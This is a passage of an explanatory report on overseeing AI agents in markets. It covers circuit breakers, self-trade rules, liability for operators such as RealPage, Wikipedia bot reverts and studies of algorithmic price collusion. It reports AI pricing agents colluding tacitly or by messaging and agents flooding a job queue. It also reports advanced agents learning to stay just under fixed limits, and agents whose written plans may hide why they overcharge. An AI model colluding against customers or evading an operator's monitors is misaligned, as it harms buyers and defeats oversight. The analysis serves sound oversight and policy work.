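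If the positions grew steadily, they grew by about \$2.5 million per second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the orders within the first second. The limit would probably also have caused some false alarms, because the account held positions from other sources.

Knight's losses averaged over \$10 million a minute. Suppose a five-minute halt would have cost it \$1 million in lost business. Investigating for five minutes with the system still running would have cost about \$51 million if the fault was real. Halting first is therefore cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 2 percent. Operators can't gather much evidence in five minutes, but they don't need much to justify a halt when the threshold is that low.

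### How exchanges and brokers halt trading

Market-wide circuit breakers compare an index with the previous day's close. The table shows the current limits in the United States and South Korea, as the MWCB Working Group and Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describe them, and the limits China briefly used in 2016.

| Market | First halt | Second halt | Market closes for the day |
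|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13% fall, 15 minutes | 20% fall |
| South Korea | 8% fall, 20 minutes | 15% fall, 20 minutes | 20% fall |
| China, January 2016 | 5% fall, 15 minutes | None | 7% fall |

South Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar, which temporarily restricts trading by programs when futures prices swing sharply. A marketplace that serves both people and AI agents could copy this and slow down only the agents.

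The right limit is hard to find. The US breaker halted trading on only five days between 1988 and March 2021. On 6 November, South Korea's exchange used its breaker for the tenth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Limits also go out of date. The first US breaker, in 1988, halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was then 12 percent. By October 1997 the limit was 350 points, but the index had risen so much that this was only 4.5 percent, and the exchanges halted trading over a fall that most people in the industry thought too small. They switched to percentages the next year. An operator that caps its agents at a fixed number of messages per minute can expect the same problem as the agents get faster.

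Price bands protect individual stocks. Under the LULD Plan in the United States, shares in large companies normally cannot trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies, the band is 10 percent. If a stock's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes while the rest of the market continues. The SEC has also approved bands for overnight trading, which the exchanges that run the plan expect to take effect on 6 December 2026.

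In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have their own emergency stop, which must be able to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system has to shut off until a member of staff turns it back on. That last rule might well have stopped Knight's server. Cancelling orders would also have helped, but only with those not yet executed.

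A halt that spans several platforms also takes full effect only when the slowest one has stopped. The US circuit breaker triggered four times in March 2020, and each time CME had to stop its related futures by hand. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in total before the futures stopped. AI agents that work on several platforms could similarly continue a conflict on one platform after a different platform has halted them.

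### When a firm's own algorithms trade with each other

A firm that runs many trading algorithms may end up on both sides of a trade when one algorithm sells to another. Ownership doesn't change, but other traders see a sale and may think the share is in demand. FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, explains its rule on these self-trades in *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014). Firms must have procedures to review their trading for, and prevent, a pattern of self-trades by related algorithms.

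FINRA presumes that a firm's algorithms are related if they belong to the same smallest unit of its internal controls, because the same people probably supervise them. The firm can rebut this, for example by showing that the algorithms cannot share information. A marketplace could adopt a similar presumption for agents with the same owner. Otherwise, an owner could have one agent buy from another to build up the seller's sales record, which might raise its ranking.

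FINRA's rule on self-trades has no numerical limit. FINRA generally regards isolated self-trades as genuine and objects to a pattern of them, so someone has to judge whether there is a pattern. Even in finance, then, regulators do not use fixed limits for everything. An operator that has verified who owns each agent could go further and block every self-trade, because the software only has to check whether the buyer and seller have the same owner.

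### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a stock market crash the previous summer. It was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5 percent by shortly after 1 p.m., and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within about seven minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7 percent and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January the index fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7 percent about two minutes after the halt ended. Investors had been able to trade for roughly 15 minutes that day. That evening the regulator suspended the breaker from 8 January, after four trading days in force, saying that its harm had outweighed its benefits.

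Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the design was poor, because anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that another 2 percent fall would lock them in until the next day. The US exchanges had made almost the same mistake in October 1997, when their first halt came at 4.5 percent and a fall of about 7 percent closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group reports that having the two limits so close together may have added to the selling once the first halt ended.

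### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Critics of circuit breakers say the approach of a halt can cause panic. A trader who wants to sell today will sell sooner if the market might close, and those sales push the price closer to the limit, which gives other traders a reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam worked out the theory in 1994. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing present a model in which prices swing more as they near the limit, which makes a halt more likely.

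The evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where shares had daily price limits, and found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of a similar acceleration toward the lower limit, where panic selling should show up. In Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into an auction lasting about five minutes, Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such magnet effect. Traders have much less reason to hurry when the wait is five minutes rather than a whole night.

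In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited China in recommending that the first US limit be raised from 7 to 10 percent. The MWCB Working Group disagreed after studying the four halts of March 2020. On each of those days the S&P 500 kept falling after the 7 percent halt but never reached the second limit of 13 percent, so that limit does not seem to have pulled prices towards it. The group also concluded that the halts had calmed the market.

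But the US evidence is weaker than it looks. A rush needs time to develop, and the index had fallen 7 percent within one second of the market opening on 16 March and in less than six minutes on two of the other days. Only the 18 March halt came several hours into normal trading. Prices might also have calmed down without any halts, and the exchanges that run the breaker were judging their own system.

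AI agents that know about a limit could rush to act before it is reached, which would trigger the halt sooner. Suppose a marketplace stops all purchases for an hour once agents have placed 1,000 orders in a minute. Every agent that sees the count reach 900 has a good reason to buy immediately. A hostile agent could also place the last 100 orders to stop its rivals from buying. Giving each owner a separate limit avoids both problems, because an agent that triggers a halt then stops only its owner's agents.

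### Circuit breakers for AI agents

Two papers from Google DeepMind apply these ideas to markets in which AI agents trade. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat the flash crash as a warning and propose three levels of oversight. At the first level, AI systems watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag anything suspicious. At the second, other automated systems can temporarily hold an account or transaction while they collect evidence. At the third, people review only the most complex, unfamiliar or serious cases.

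Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, turn this into a proposal for circuit breakers. Seb Krier, a co-author, argues elsewhere for letting agents bargain freely, so the two positions are compatible. The breaker would respond to signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of a resource. Its responses would range from raising the cost of each transaction or limiting how often particular agents can make requests to pausing all non-essential activity. The system would resume full operation once somebody had worked out what happened and, if necessary, contained it.

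The paper also points out that stopping one agent may not be enough, because the agent may have handed parts of its task to others. The operator therefore needs a record of every task an agent delegates. The operator also needs a safe way to restart the work if the halt was a mistake.

Neither paper gives numbers for its limits. *Distributional AGI Safety* does not specify how fast transactions must rise, how long a pause should last, which activity counts as essential, or who pays for an unnecessary halt. US exchanges needed more than two decades and several failures to settle on 7, 13 and 20 percent, and they had long records of share prices to work from. Operators can learn some of what they need from tests. If honest agents never make more than two requests a second, a limit of ten leaves them plenty of room and would still have caught the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue at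 30 a second.

*Distributional AGI Safety* also warns that advanced agents will probably learn to stay just below a fixed limit. It therefore proposes changing the triggers over time and keeping them secret, whereas stock exchanges publish theirs. Secrecy keeps agents from rushing towards a limit, but it also prevents honest owners from designing agents that respect it. For dangerous actions such as deleting shared files, publishing the limit seems better, because the operator wants to prevent these actions, not just detect them. Secrecy makes more sense for the signs that prompt an investigation.

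### Conflicts that never trigger a halt

Automatic halts need something that software can count and that changes before most of the damage is done. Some agent conflicts meet these conditions much better than others.

| Conflict | What the operator could limit | Would a halt come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flood a shared system with requests | Requests per second from each owner | Yes, almost immediately |
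| An agent makes runaway purchases | Total spending | Yes, if software enforces the limit before each purchase |
| Agents drive a price up or down in a loop | Distance from the recent average price | Usually, if the price moves fast |
| Agents delete one another's files | Deletions per minute | Only if the first few deletions are harmless or reversible |
| A stronger agent gets better deals than a weaker one | Nothing obvious, since each price looks normal | No |
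| Sellers gradually raise prices together | Nothing obvious, since prices move slowly and then stay still | No |

In the two-seller pricing game, colluding agents could easily avoid a halt. Suppose the operator pauses any seller whose price is more than 5 percent away from its average over the last five periods. Two sellers that each raise their price by 1.6 percent per period will stay inside that band and go from the competitive price of 1.473 to the monopoly price of 1.925 in 17 periods. Their prices then stop moving, so a rule based on sudden changes would not catch them. If honest prices vary as much as the earlier example of a running test assumed, the same 5 percent rule would also pause honest sellers in most periods. A wider band would solve that problem but let colluding sellers raise their prices faster.

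The operator could instead set a fixed maximum price of, say, 1.60. This would prevent most of the overcharging. But if both sellers' unit costs rose by 15 percent, the competitive price would be about 1.61, and the operator would be halting sellers that had done nothing wrong. To set the maximum correctly, it would have to know the sellers' costs, which a host usually doesn't know.

For collusion, *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes searching transaction records for suspicious patterns and making agents put down a deposit that they lose if they misbehave, rather than relying on circuit breakers. The running test for price changes may detect a gradual rise, but by the time it raises an alarm there is no emergency for a pause to interrupt. Pausing both sellers would leave customers with nothing to buy, and the sellers could return at the same price unless the operator also changed something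 else.

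## The case for holding operators to a legal duty to act

Each approach so far lets the operator decide whether to act. Competition authorities and scholars of AI accountability object that the operator should be legally responsible for harm it knew or should have known about, because it chose the agents' goal, keeps the profit and can stop the agents.

In March 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice told a court "that hotel companies cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws", as Jain and Kiran (2025) recount in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* Shavit and colleagues likewise want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

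### Why operators wait too long

In the earlier example, collusion would cost customers \$10,000, and an operator that counts the whole loss should use the effective measure once collusion is 21 percent likely. Suppose the operator counts only \$1,000, because that is what it would lose if some customers left. Its own threshold is then

$$\frac{1{,}500 + 500}{0.8 \times 1{,}000 + 1{,}500} \approx 0.87.$$

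At a probability of 0.8, the operator would still leave the agents alone, although intervening would cut the total expected cost to everyone from \$8,000 to \$2,400.

An operator that profits from the collusion is worse. Let $C$ be the harm it counts and $G$ its gain if the collusion continues. It intervenes only if

$$p\,e\,(C - G) > (1-p)F + K.$$

If $G$ is at least as large as $C$, the left side is zero or negative while the right side is still positive, so this operator never acts, even when it is certain.

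The owners of the agents in the two-seller pricing game profit from collusion. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price earns each owner an extra 11.4 per period, while customers lose a total of 38.8. A marketplace that takes 10 percent of sales revenue gains almost nothing, because lower sales nearly offset the higher prices and its commission rises only from 13.9 to 14.0. But it would also gain nothing by ending the collusion, so even a small cost of intervening is enough to deter it.

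Legal liability can make up the difference. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) in its case against the rent-software company RealPage explains that people injured by an antitrust violation can sue in US federal courts for three times their damages. If the operator counts \$1,000 of a \$10,000 loss, triple damages make it count the other \$9,000 only if the operator has at least a 30 percent chance of having to pay. With a 10 percent chance, it counts \$4,000 and acts at a probability of 0.43, which is better than 0.87 but still twice what it should be.

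### The poster sellers

The easiest cases are those where people made the agreement and software carried it out. David Topkins, an executive at an online seller of posters and framed art, and his co-conspirators fixed the prices of certain posters on Amazon Marketplace from about September 2013 to January 2014, according to the Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*. They chose pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes, then wrote code instructing the software to follow their agreement, according to the charge quoted in PYMNTS's *Justice Department Pursues First Case Of Online Price Fixing*.

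In 2015 Topkins agreed to plead guilty to ordinary price fixing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and to pay a \$20,000 fine. In a similar case in 2016, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to keep the agreement.

Neither authority needed a new legal theory, because there was a human agreement to prove. Both acted against the sellers rather than Amazon, the host.

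### RealPage and the landlords

In the RealPage case, the alleged agreement was harder to see. RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. According to the Department of Justice, the software drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. It would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but it could recommend one above the matching ceiling.

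The department sued in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. It objected to each landlord's contract with RealPage, arguing that by signing up, the landlords agreed to share sensitive data and to align how they set rents. It did not allege that they had met and settled on a price. The complaint also accused RealPage of monopolising, or trying to monopolise, the market for such software.

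The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. A judge approved it the following May, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its main terms limit what the software can know and do:

- When it recommends a rent, the software generally can't use competitors' non-public data.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
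- If the software lets prices rise above the ceiling by some percentage, it must let them fall below the floor by the same percentage, and each landlord sets that percentage itself.
- RealPage can't pressure or pay landlords to accept its recommendations.
- A monitor whom the government chooses, and RealPage pays, checks compliance for three years. The government can also inspect the code.

The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. RealPage paid no damages to the government and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025).

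According to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly \$360M to renters*, renters settled their class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers for nearly \$360 million, and a federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements. The landlords Greystar and LivCor each agreed to pay \$7 million to a group of nine states.

Other claims are still open. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's case against RealPage was continuing when the judge approved the federal deal. A group of states has told the court that the deal does not end their claims. Five attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for their residents, because the renters' own settlements bar those claims (the ruling is covered in Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for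 the District of Columbia's jury trial.

The terms give operators a useful list of safeguards, most of which would suit a pricing agent as well as rent software. But the case was a very slow way to stop a conflict. About three and a half years passed between the first renters' suits, in late 2022, and the approval of the federal settlement. A legal duty works mainly by making operators act before anyone sues. RealPage's settlements also leave operators unsure what the law requires, since no trial court has had to decide whether the software's design was illegal.

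### California and New York change the rules

Two states have tried to make such cases easier to bring. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The law, published by Public.Law as *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, makes it illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting its recommended price.

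The definition covers public as well as confidential data, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), so two sellers whose agents use the same pricing service and read each other's listings might well fall under it. But they would break the law only if there was also conspiracy or coercion, so the law probably bans little that was legal before, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms*. The law does not affect a business that uses its own software.

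AB 325 may matter more because it makes lawsuits harder to dismiss early. A complaint under California's antitrust law now only has to show that a conspiracy is plausible. It doesn't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases can therefore reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which for AI agents would include instructions and logs. It is unclear whether federal courts will apply the easier standard, according to Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026).

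New York went further, but only for rents. Under a law in force since 15 December 2025, a landlord that knowingly or recklessly bases rents on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function" counts as having made an unlawful agreement. That function includes collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7882* (2025). Using the recommended rent as a basis for the decision may be enough, even if the landlord doesn't adopt it, according to JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting*. The law also bans running such software for competing landlords.

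RealPage challenged the law, and on 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the rule for landlords. She held that the software's recommendations are commercial speech, so the state must show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goal. She found that RealPage would probably win on this point, but called it a "close call", according to *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026). New York's attorney general has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request.

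The reasoning could limit other laws about pricing advice, but it applies less obviously to an agent that sets the price itself, because such an agent gives no advice.

### When the agents never make an agreement

Suppose two sellers run separate agents that share no data or software supplier, and the agents collude tacitly, through public prices alone. The customers are as badly off as if the owners had agreed to fix prices, but it is unclear whether anyone has broken the law.

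Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. The UK's main prohibition requires an "agreement or concerted practice", as the Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026) explains. Neither covers a human seller who sees a rival's price and decides on her own not to undercut it. Courts have tolerated this partly because they could hardly order a manager to ignore a price that everybody can see. Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, accept in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* that current competition law does not deal well with purely automated collusion.

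In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington argued that courts look for communication between people because they cannot see the strategy in a manager's head. But an authority can examine a program's strategy in its code. He would therefore ban pricing algorithms that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting, whether or not anyone had agreed to collude. To work out what to ban, researchers would let learning programs set prices in simulated markets, separate those that colluded from those that competed, and look for properties that only the colluding programs had.

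A test for such a ban might work as follows in the two-seller pricing game. First, the tester shows the agent a history in which both sellers have charged the monopoly price of 1.93. An agent that maximizes only current-period profit would cut its price to about 1.66, whereas a colluding agent would stay at 1.93. Next, the tester shows it a history in which the rival has just cut to 1.66. The short-sighted agent would now charge about 1.55, and one that punishes price cuts might drop to the competitive price of 1.47 or lower.

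A gap of 0.08 is only about half the standard deviation assumed in the running test for price changes, so one trial would prove little. But the tester can average the results of 100 independent trials, which reduces the random error to about 0.015.

Outside a simulation, the tester would also need to know costs and demand to calculate what a competing seller would charge. Many honest shops promise to match any lower price, which looks a lot like punishing a rival for cutting its price. Harrington's ban would have to leave these shops alone without making it easy for colluding sellers to pass as one of them. Language models also have no readable pricing rule in their code, so the authority would have to rely on trials, and the owner could change the agent's behaviour afterwards by editing a sentence in its instructions.

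Jain and Kiran would require firms to disclose those instructions and to test agents with differently worded ones before use. They propose the tests because two agents in their small simulation divided the market faster under neutral wording about efficiency than under aggressive wording. They also propose a safe harbour for firms whose agents decide independently, so operators would know when they have done enough.

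In the UK, the CMA may also be able to use a market investigation to remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms had reached an understanding. This power fits cases where sellers have merely learned to match prices. But it gives each operator less reason to act early, because the investigation is meant to fix the market and the CMA doesn't have to find that anyone broke the law.

The CMA's March 2026 statement also suggests steps that firms may take to stay within existing law. They should keep competitors' confidential information out of their pricing, even when it arrives through a software supplier. Where needed, they should audit the data and methods behind their prices, stress-test the wording of prompts and tell language models explicitly not to collude. These steps are only suggestions, but firms that break the law can be fined up to 10 percent of their annual turnover,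 and individuals can be disqualified as directors or convicted of a crime. The CMA also offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels, including algorithmic ones, which raises the chance of getting caught.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a duty to intervene, and it doesn't depend on an agreement. It applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system in their professional work. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the responsible authority.

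"Reason to think" is a much lower standard than proof, and the duty begins before anyone has been hurt. If an employer's agents compete for the same staff and assign people dangerously long shifts, the employer would probably have to stop the agents.

However, most of the conflicts described so far fall outside the Act's rules on high-risk systems. High-risk uses include hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance, but not ordinary retail pricing. An inflated poster price also doesn't endanger anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. And a marketplace that only admits other people's agents is not normally their deployer.

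The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

### Operators that would rather not know

If the law punishes only operators that knew about the harm, an operator's safest course may be to keep no logs and avoid investigating, because once it finds collusion it has to act or face liability.

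A "should have known" standard closes that gap, but courts then have to decide how much investigation is reasonable. A well-known test in US negligence law requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose reading a market's logs costs \$300 and would settle whether the agents are colluding. If they are, the effective measure costs \$500 and prevents \$8,000 of harm, a net saving of \$7,500. When collusion is 5 percent likely, reading the logs saves \$375 on average, more than the \$300 cost, so the operator should read them. At 2 percent it saves only \$150, so the operator can reasonably leave them unread.

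New York's "reckless disregard" standard falls between the two, since it covers a landlord that ignores an obvious risk but not one that is merely careless. Regulators can also reward operators for looking for problems. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

### Liability that discourages useful agents

The CMA acknowledges that pricing software can cut costs and help new firms compete. An operator that is liable for every harm but gets only part of these benefits may intervene too often, or not deploy agents at all.

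Suppose liability makes the operator in the earlier example count the full \$10,000, but it bears only \$300 of the \$1,500 disturbance cost, and honest sellers and their customers bear the rest. Its threshold for intervening drops to 800 / 8,300, or about 0.10. At a probability of 0.15, it would then interrupt the agents even though leaving them alone has a lower total cost. Requiring the operator to compensate honest sellers for mistaken interventions would correct this, as would a narrower duty that applies only to serious harm, or a safe harbour for operators that tested their agents and kept monitoring them.

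### Hosts and agents they did not build

A legal duty to act is easier to justify for an agent's owner than for its host, because the owner can rewrite the agent's instructions and the host can't. A court could order RealPage to change the software that produced the recommendations, because RealPage ran it. Amazon, as a host, could not have rewritten the poster sellers' code.

Hosts see things that owners don't, such as every seller's prices side by side. A law could reasonably require a large marketplace to verify who owns each agent, keep transaction records, investigate credible signs of collusion and suspend an agent whose owner refuses to fix it. Even these duties would be expensive for small hosts. The Wikimedia Foundation, which has far more resources than most volunteer-run sites, took months to discover that the agents editing its wikis were probably OpenAI's.

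## Can operators tell harmful conduct from ordinary rivalry?

Holding operators responsible for harm they should have known about is fair only if they could have recognised it at the time. The threshold formula also depends on recognising harm, because an operator that misjudges $p$, the probability of harm, will act at the wrong times however carefully it chose its threshold.

### A false alarm on Wikipedia

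*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) used Wikipedia's public edit records to study conflict among bots on 13 language editions over roughly the site's first ten years. It measured disagreement by counting reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On the English edition, each bot had reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with an average of 3 times for human editors reverting other humans. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. The paper concluded that bots designed to work together "may end up in continuous disagreement".

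They did point out that bots edit far more than people do, and that a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts. They also traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintained links between language editions.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that most of these reverts were fights at all. Both had taken part in Wikipedia for over ten years. They collected 924,945 reverts between bots from seven language editions, covering 2001 to 2016, and examined them in four steps:

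1. They measured how long each edit had stood before another bot undid it. For articles, the median was 62 days, which is slow for a fight.
2. They counted how often the reverted bot hit back on the same article. In 93.9 percent of cases it never did.
3. They read individual cases, including the discussions and approvals behind them.
4. They sorted the reverts by the short summary that a bot leaves with each edit, using more than 60 text patterns, and checked random samples by hand.

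Almost 96 percent of the reverts in articles were link maintenance. When a person renames an article, a bot updates the pages that point to the old title. If somebody later changes the name back, another bot updates those pages again, which restores the earlier text. The two bots may run the same code. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that genuine conflict accounts for at most 4 percent of article reverts, and probably about 0.5 percent.

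The two teams also counted retaliation differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that in 46 percent of English bot pairs that had clashed, each bot had reverted the other at least once, but those reverts could be on different articles. Two bots that tidy huge numbers of links will eventually undo each other's work somewhere.

An operator that sees one bot undo another's edit should therefore start with a $p$ of about 0.005. It can do better by considering only reverts made within 180 days, between two bots that clashed more than once on the same page. Geiger and Halfaker's data contain about 30,600 such reverts, of which 3,007 may be real conflict, so $p$ rises to about 0.10. In the earlier examples, that would justify a warning (threshold 0.06) but not the effective measure (threshold 0.21).

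To tell harmful conduct from ordinary rivalry, someone has to read the individual case. MathBot and FrescoBot were in a real conflict over how to format links, and reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II remove references that AnomieBOT kept restoring, for a total of 396 reverts. CyberBot II's edit summaries still described this as rescuing sources, so an operator that relied on them would have mistaken the damage for maintenance. But the largest apparent attack, in which Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days, was a clean-up that Wikipedia's editors had approved beforehand, and anyone could have looked up the approval.

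### Programs that learned to charge high prices

A harmful pricing arrangement can look calm, the reverse of the Wikipedia case, where harmless work looked like a fight. Calvano and colleagues exposed one such arrangement with their forced price cuts. The rival's response, which they interpreted as punishment, made the cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Adding sellers weakened the collusion but didn't end it. The extra profit fell from about 85 percent of the monopoly gain with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

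They needed evidence of punishment because programs can also overcharge by mistake. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, learning programs kept prices up by holding back output. The effect was even larger when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory, although such programs can't punish anyone.

The main objection is that Calvano's programs took far too long to learn. At middling settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or 97 years for a seller that changed its price every hour. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined Q-learning, the trial-and-error method these programs use, and doubted that it poses much of a cartel risk in practice. The published version adds that collusion would require all the sellers to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though another pricing rule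 would earn more. Competitors would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate that closely. The paper finds no reason yet for authorities to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, apart from those that people use or design to collude. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, found little evidence that firms commonly set prices with Q-learning.

These are good reasons not to worry much about Q-learning. But Calvano's programs began raising their prices long before they settled, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in some runs. The objection is weaker still for language models, because they are already trained when sellers start using them. Two sellers that subscribe to the same popular model also end up with near-identical pricing agents without communicating,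 so similarity is no longer a sign of a secret agreement.

### What a forced price cut can prove

A newer study, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), casts doubt on the punishment itself. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same pricing game, then stopped them from learning further. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival followed in 1,013 pairs, and prices nearly always recovered afterwards, as in the original experiment.

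They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival dropped its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, even though a cartel member has no obvious reason to punish a price increase. The recovery was equally uninformative, since the programs in 914 pairs went back to their usual prices from every possible starting point, and even pairs with random pricing rules returned to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time.

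Two more tests counted more strongly against the punishment theory. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched the programs against an opponent that holds a high price until someone undercuts it and then competes forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs had undercut it. The researchers also calculated each program's best plan against its own partner, which would have raised profits by an average of 17.5 percent, or 10.4 percent in five pairs trained more like Calvano's. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the price cuts that would raise their profits, rather than because retaliation would make every cut unprofitable.

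Calvano and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, that prices were just drifting back to their resting point. They thought this would make it hard to explain why, after a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering. The response to price rises weakens that argument. Calvano and colleagues also found that programs that gave less weight to future profits colluded much less, as the punishment theory predicts. Their extra profit fell from over 80 percent of the monopoly gain to 16 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only one weight on future profits, so their study doesn't account for that result. They accept that a strategy that punishes price rises as well as cuts is possible in theory.

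Customers overpay whichever account is right, so the dispute barely changes an operator's estimate of $p$ or $H$. It could change $e$, the share of the harm that a given measure prevents. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained separately, average prices fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The high prices depended on which programs were paired, so an operator that tests a pricing agent with one partner learns little about how it will behave with another.

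The dispute also exposes a flaw in the collusion test sketched in the discussion of legal duties. That test shows an agent a history in which its rival has just cut its price. The tester should also show the agent a history in which the rival has just raised its price. If the agent responds the same way to both, the tester has not shown that it punishes undercutting.

### How a few words changed the prices

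Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for language model agents. Both told the agent to pursue long-run profit and explore many strategies. One also warned it not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that the seller with the lower price usually sells more.

The researchers ran each version 21 times with GPT-4. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level, but the wording about profitability led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. In some runs, prices rose above the monopoly level, where both sellers would earn more by charging less. The general pattern also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

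An operator that read the instructions would find nothing wrong with either version. Asking the model would not help either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

The agents' written plans were more useful. When Fish and colleagues inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war into these plans, the next price rose by an average of 0.039 over 3,024 trials, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered the price by 0.038.

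The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which may itself have had an effect. But the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, so the erasure can't explain both results.

Operators who read those plans would still miss a lot. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences the agents wrote, about one in 370, mentioned a price war. Planting a worry about price wars also had less effect on agents with the wording about profitability (0.020) than on the others (0.058). Fish and colleagues suggest that the agents with that wording were already inclined to avoid price wars, even though they seldom wrote about them. If so, the plans of the agents that charged the most may not show why they did.

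The prices showed weak signs of retaliation. When a rival had charged 10 cents more in the previous period, an agent charged about 1 cent more under the wording about profitability and about 0.2 cents more under the other wording, all else equal. This pattern fits a scheme of rewards and punishments, but a shop that just tracks its competitors' prices would produce it too.

### Agents that can talk to one another

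Collusion is much easier to detect when the agents can send messages. The price floors that Anthropic's sellers agreed on by round 3 began with a first-round message in which one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which of them would cover which niches. An operator reading those messages could have detected the collusion without statistical analysis.

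The exact price matching that continued without a channel is much weaker evidence, because honest sellers of similar goods with identical costs may also end up at the same price. But competition should push that price down towards the wholesale cost, which was 10 for every seller in this game. An operator that knows this cost can tell that a shared price of 11 is more consistent with competition than one of 18, but a host usually doesn't know what its sellers pay.

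An operator that closes private channels may therefore lose its best evidence without ending the collusion. The operator may do better to let agents talk where it can read their messages, at least while it is still deciding whether there is a problem.

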